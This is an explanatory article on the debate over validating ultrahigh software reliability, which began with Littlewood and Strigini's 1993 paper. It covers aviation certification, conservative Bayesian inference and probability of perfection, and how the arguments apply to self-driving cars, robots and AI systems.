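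In this case, about 91,000 hours (ten years) of testing without a failure would lower the expected failure rate to 2 × 10^-9. But this assumes that a bad system would fail often enough to be detected in that time. If its failure rate were 10^-7, reaching the same expected rate would take about 22 million failure-free hours, or 2,500 years. An assessor who does not know how high a bad system's failure rate would be has to allow for both cases.

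### Aviation's answer

DO-178B, the civil aviation guidance on software, sorts programs into levels by how serious the consequences of a failure would be, and sets development and verification objectives for each level rather than failure rates. Its drafters looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification, and concluded that none gave results they could trust to the degree required. DO-178C, which replaced it in 2011 with few changes to the core text, warns that meeting a level's objectives does not assign a failure rate to the software.

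Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that regulators required a very low probability of failure but would accept some other, insufficient method because nobody could demonstrate it. They thought that guidelines on good practice "fall far short of providing the assurance needed". They acknowledged that certifiers had traditionally left design faults out of hardware reliability figures too, which was sometimes reasonable because the designs were simple and changed slowly.

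Daniels and Tudor reply that the guidance has worked. By 2021, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service and DO-178B was nearly 30 years old. They write that in that time no investigation had attributed a hull loss in passenger service (an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) to software that was developed under the guidance but failed to implement its requirements correctly. They conclude that meeting the objectives has been sufficient and that the situation is better than Littlewood and Strigini claimed in 1993.

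For them the weak link is the requirements. They give three examples of software that did what its requirements specified and contributed to accidents:

- **Warsaw, 1993.** An Airbus A320 overran the runway. The software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust because it required weight on both main landing gear legs.
- **São Paulo, 2007.** Another A320 overran the runway after the pilot moved only one of the two thrust levers into reverse. The software required both levers to be at idle or in reverse before it would deploy either thrust reverser.
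- **Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019.** Two aircraft crashed after a sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow failed. The requirements then made the software push the nose down.

These cases make the record less reassuring than it sounds. Daniels and Tudor count only failures to implement requirements, but the 10^-9 limit, as Littlewood and Strigini understood it, also covers failures caused by a mistaken specification. The 737 MAX accidents are evidence against the claim that certification had shown the system to be safe, though they are not evidence of poor programming.

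In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini called aviation's record "extraordinarily impressive" and accepted that some systems may have achieved ultrahigh reliability. But they pointed out that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, and that Daniels and Tudor had made it in a "rather hand-waving manner". To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems had achieved 10^-9 and that following the guidance was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the next aircraft type would achieve it too.

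That estimate would use the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule again, with n as the number of systems rather than flying hours. If 30 systems had all succeeded, the rule would give a 1 in 32 chance that the next one would fail. Littlewood and Strigini expected a proper estimate to imply too high a probability of catastrophic failure over the life of an aircraft type, although testing and operation could then reduce that probability.

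Service records can also give a direct estimate of the failure rates of existing systems. Littlewood and colleagues cite an analysis of FAA records that covered avionics software whose failures had led the FAA to issue safety directives. It tentatively estimated failure rates between 10^-6 and 10^-8 per hour. Systems without such failures had much lower rates. In 2015, Littlewood inferred from Boeing's accident statistics that critical computer systems on aircraft such as the A320 had demonstrated a rate of about 10^-8 per hour over hundreds of millions of hours of operation. This was one of the largest service records available, but the demonstrated rate was still ten times higher than the requirement allowed.

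A new aircraft type has no such record, and Littlewood thought its makers probably could not show before certification that it would be safer than current aircraft. He had heard a regulator suggest not flying on a new type until it had flown a few million hours without a failure. By the classical formula, three million failure-free hours give 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10^-6 per hour, which is a thousand times the permitted rate.

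## How was the paper received, and what has been built on it?

Littlewood and Strigini ended their paper with advice on how to use computers in dangerous systems without making claims that nobody could support. Since then, they and their colleagues have worked mostly on the related problem of how much risk people take when they rely on a safety claim that may be wrong.

### Ways out

Engineers can design a larger system so that it does not need ultrahigh dependability from its software. British nuclear inspectors already worked this way. Under their draft guidance of 1991, nobody could assume that safety-critical software had a probability of failure on demand below 10^-4, so a plant that needed a lower probability had to have separate protection as well. Sizewell B's software originally had to meet the 10^-4 figure, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for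 Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). When experts could not agree that the evidence supported it, a review of the whole plant's safety case found that 10^-3 was enough, partly because the engineers could claim higher dependability for the hardwired system.

Designers can also make software easier to validate by keeping the dangerous functions simple and separate. Assessors can then look only for dangerous failures in a small subsystem, rather than for every departure from the specification. This makes the analysis more trustworthy but does not produce a failure probability.

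When a complex computer was unavoidable, Littlewood and Strigini wanted the decision to deploy it to be based on the dependability that assessors could validate. Fly-by-wire aircraft, for example, have some protection against pilot error, so the software may prevent some accidents and cause others. If the protection would prevent one accident in every five million flight hours (2 × 10^-7 per hour), but assessors can validate the software only to a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour, the evidence does not show that the new aircraft is safer than the old one, though it may well be. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini added that regulators could openly set a less strict requirement for a system's early life. The debate would then be about acceptable risk, a political question, and nobody would have to overstate the technical evidence.

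### Reception

By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were arguing with two groups who wanted to do without failure probabilities for software. The first was made up of practitioners, some of whom Littlewood and Strigini respected. These practitioners thought that putting probabilities on design faults was infeasible, and that trying to do so wasted resources and tempted people to delude themselves. They tended to dislike existing certification and wanted better, non-numerical methods. The second group defended existing certification, citing arguments like those in the 1993 paper. They reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, DO-178B was right not to require it.

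Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups disagreed about which practices make accidents rarer, and that this is a question about probabilities. Ten years later, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini (2021) was still answering engineers who said "don't make up numbers!" Littlewood and Strigini's reply is sound, but settling which practices work better would take data. In their 2011 retrospective, they complained that nobody was collecting them. For example, there were no records of how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false.

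The fixed limit that supporters read into the paper annoyed Littlewood and Strigini as well. They thought it absurd to apply one limit to everything from a reactor protection system with a few lines of code to a national air traffic control network. People still read the paper this way. Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, quotes Ladkin as writing that the 1993 paper ruled out statistical evaluation as a way to establish SIL 2 to SIL 4, the top three of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. For systems that run continuously, this is fair in practice, since even the weakest SIL 2 requirement, 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour, would take about 340 years of failure-free testing on one copy. But for systems that act on demand, the weakest SIL 2 requirement is a 10^-2 probability of dangerous failure per demand, which about 300 failure-free demands can support with 95% confidence.

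Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, needed a probability of failure on demand of 10^-9, a hundredth of the figure for Sizewell B.

### Claims that may be wrong

Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that if they rewrote the paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on confidence. An assessor is uncertain both about when a system will fail and about whether the assessment itself is right, because its assumptions may be false or the test equipment may have missed failures.

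In his 2025 slides, Strigini showed how much the second kind of uncertainty can matter. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10^-7 per flight, as their makers claimed, but the other 10% have a probability of 10^-2. A passenger who boards a new type and knows nothing else about it faces a risk of up to:

0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3

Almost all of this risk comes from the second term, so a manufacturer would barely reduce it by arguing for 10^-9 instead of 10^-7 with the same confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a milder example, with 99% confidence in 10^-9 and a 10^-3 probability of failure if the claim is wrong. The risk is still about 10^-5, ten thousand times the claimed figure.

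The numbers are illustrative, and the first example is pessimistic, because no modern airliner type has had an accident rate anywhere near one in a hundred flights. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that certified claims are sometimes wrong. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often such claims are wrong and by how much, because the result depends almost entirely on those two figures.

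Writers on global catastrophes use the same arithmetic. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

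### How safe flights reduce the risk

Accident-free flights make it more likely that the original claim was right. Let x be the doubt about the claim, y the claimed accident probability per flight, and z the probability if the claim is wrong. After n flights without an accident, Bayes' theorem gives a risk on the next flight of:

[(1 − x) y (1 − y)^n + x z (1 − z)^n] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x (1 − z)^n]

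With Strigini's numbers, the risk falls from 10^-3 to about 1.5 × 10^-7 after 1,000 flights without an accident, because an aircraft type with one accident per hundred flights would almost certainly have crashed by then. But this calculation assumes that a bad type's accident rate is known to be exactly 10^-2, and a bad type with a lower rate could easily survive 1,000 flights.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, removes that assumption. Given only the assessor's 90% confidence in 10^-7, it finds the value of z that makes the risk highest. This value is neither very high, because an accident would already have happened, nor very low, because z would then add little to the risk. It is close to 1/n, where n is the number of safe flights. After 1,000 safe flights, that is about one accident per 1,000 flights, which gives a risk of 3.9 × 10^-5. The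 2011 paper's tables contain the same figure for an almost identical case.

The last column of the table below adds what Strigini calls a backup claim, in which the assessor is certain that the accident probability is at most 10^-4 even if the main claim is wrong.

| Accident-free flights | Bad types have a rate of 10^-2 | Rate of bad types unknown | Unknown, but at most 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
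| 0 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 0.1 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10^-4 | 3.9 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 3.9 × 10^-5 | 9.2 × 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 4.0 × 10^-6 | 4.0 × 10^-6 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 4.9 × 10^-7 | 4.9 × 10^-7 |

The backup claim helps most at the start, when there is no record to rely on, and stops helping after about 10,000 flights. Strigini uses this to explain why regulators like to see evidence for modest claims, even though that evidence would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

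### Probability of perfection

The worst-case risk in this calculation never falls below the original claim of 10^-7, however many safe flights accumulate, because the method treats every system that meets the claim as if it only just met it. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs to assign some probability to the system having no dangerous faults at all, which is called its probability of perfection.

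Bishop and colleagues calculated how belief in the software's perfection affects the result for an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below 5 × 10^-4. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the worst-case probability of failure is 5.4 × 10^-4 if none of the 90 percentage points are belief in perfection, 1.9 × 10^-4 if 50 are, and 3.9 × 10^-5 if all 90 are.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that a belief about whether a program is perfect suits the evidence software developers have. Developers who follow good practice try to avoid faults, remove them or prove that there are none, so their work bears more clearly on whether a program is perfect than on whether an imperfect one fails once in 10^4 hours or once in 10^8. Bishop and colleagues likewise thought that experts would be more comfortable saying that a simple, formally verified system might be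 completely right than that a complex one must contain faults but will hardly ever fail.

Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, also applied the idea to systems with two different channels. Suppose that a complex protection system fails on one demand in 1,000, and that a simple backup has a 99% probability of perfection. If the backup is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is not, at worst it fails whenever the main system does. The pair's probability of failure on demand is therefore at most 0.01 × 10^-3 = 10^-5. The assessor can multiply the two figures without assuming that the channels fail independently. But this treats the main system's failure probability as known. If it is uncertain too, one mistake, such as an error in a shared specification, could make both figures too optimistic.

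### Starting small

Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo applied the same idea to a system's future record in 2013. Let θ be the probability of perfection and q the unknown accident probability per flight of an imperfect system. After n safe flights, the chance of another m without an accident is:

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

The table gives the lowest value that any q can produce when θ is 95%.

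| Further flights | Chance of no accident, worst case |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many as so far | 99.8% |
| As many as so far | 98.7% |
| Ten times as many | 96.4% |
| Any number | 95.0% |

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use this model to explain how regulators can reasonably approve aircraft that nobody could test for a billion hours. On the first day, a regulator needs confidence only in the first few months of service by the first few aircraft, and test flights can supply much of it. If those months pass safely, they support confidence in a longer period with a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10^4 hours of testing might be adequate. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby calls the model a "rational reconstruction" of how aircraft software certification works, and notes that regulators can also ground the fleet and have a fault fixed,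 as they did with the Boeing 787.

Bloomfield and Rushby also write that an assessor with 95% prior confidence who sees n hours without a failure can expect another 10n without one. The table shows that little of this confidence comes from the test. Before any flight, the assessor already had a 95% chance of never seeing an accident, and n flights without one raise the chance of none in the next 10n only to 96.4%. Littlewood and Strigini had also found in 1993 that most of the final confidence was there at the start. An assurance case has to justify the 95%, and there is no agreed way to turn an assurance case into a number.

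The argument therefore supports cautious early service. After 1,000 safe flights, Strigini's passenger faces a worst-case risk of about 4 × 10^-5 per flight, so the chance of an accident in the next 100 flights is at most 0.4%. A regulator might accept that risk for a few closely monitored aircraft. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (2025), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini offer this kind of reasoning as a more solid basis for current practice in authorising early operation.

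It does not support certification at 10^-9 from the outset. When a system has no record and there is no limit on how bad it could be, the worst-case risk is x + y − xy, which is always at least as large as the doubt x. To treat 10^-9 as established, an assessor would need less than one chance in a billion of being wrong. Failure-free service reduces the worst-case risk slowly. For an assessor who is 90% confident in a rate of 5 × 10^-10 per hour, bringing the worst-case expected rate down to 10^-9 would take about 79 million failure-free hours, or more than 20 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day.

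The worst case also depends on the question being asked. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution for the probability of surviving future demands in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, and stress that conservatism is relative. In the 95% example, after 1,000 safe flights, the most dangerous hidden accident rate for the next flight is about 1 in 1,000. For the next 10,000 flights it is about 1 in 4,000, because an aircraft type with that rate is more likely to have survived so far and would still probably crash later. An assessor who used the first rate for the next 10,000 flights would report a 98.1% chance of no accident instead of 96.4%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn against this mistake in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving vehicles.

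### Vehicles, robots and AI

Self-driving cars have requirements as extreme as those of aircraft. In *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) use the example of a limit of one death per 10^10 miles. By the classical formula, 95% confidence that the cars meet this limit would take 30 billion miles without a death. They recommend releasing cars gradually, so that the early cars' record can justify a larger fleet. This is harder for cars than for airliners if manufacturers change the driving software often, because each new version needs an argument that miles driven with earlier versions still count as evidence.

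*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites the 1993 paper when discussing the length of tests. It models a robot's mission as a set of states with a probability of moving from each to the next. Some of these moves are catastrophic failures that nobody has yet observed. Giving them zero probability would be reckless, so the model uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst probability consistent with what the assessor believes and has seen.

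According to Bloomfield and Rushby, justified confidence in a critical system requires near-complete understanding of how it works. Engineers do not have that understanding of components built by machine learning. One response, which follows the 1993 paper's advice, is to trust the AI component as little as possible and guard it with a simpler component that engineers can assure by conventional means. A guard might stop a robot arm whenever it leaves a permitted area, whatever the AI commands. Guarding a vehicle on a public road is harder, because the guard has to locate the other vehicles and may need machine learning to detect them.

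*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which draws on Bloomfield and Rushby, also discusses the trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in it, here for the most capable AI systems. A developer could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, with less confidence in the supporting argument, or claim only that harm above some threshold has at most a stated probability, with more confidence.

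Even modest reliability claims are difficult to support for language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites the 1993 paper when discussing bounds for rare events. It argues that a benchmark score is not a reliability claim, because the benchmark's questions may not resemble what a particular user asks. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were nine-tenths of the first kind would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. Small changes in wording or layout can also change accuracy. A study that Zhao cites found that the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

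Zhao proposes that each claim specify a version of a service, a group of users and a kind of failure. In an invented example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if it can show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations fail seriously. Its tests give an estimated rate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company cannot accept the model. Checking even this loose requirement takes a sample that matches real use and a reliable way to judge the answers. Zhao has not yet tested the whole framework in practice, and excludes security from it. Attackers choose their inputs, so they may succeed often even when the average failure rate among ordinary users is low.
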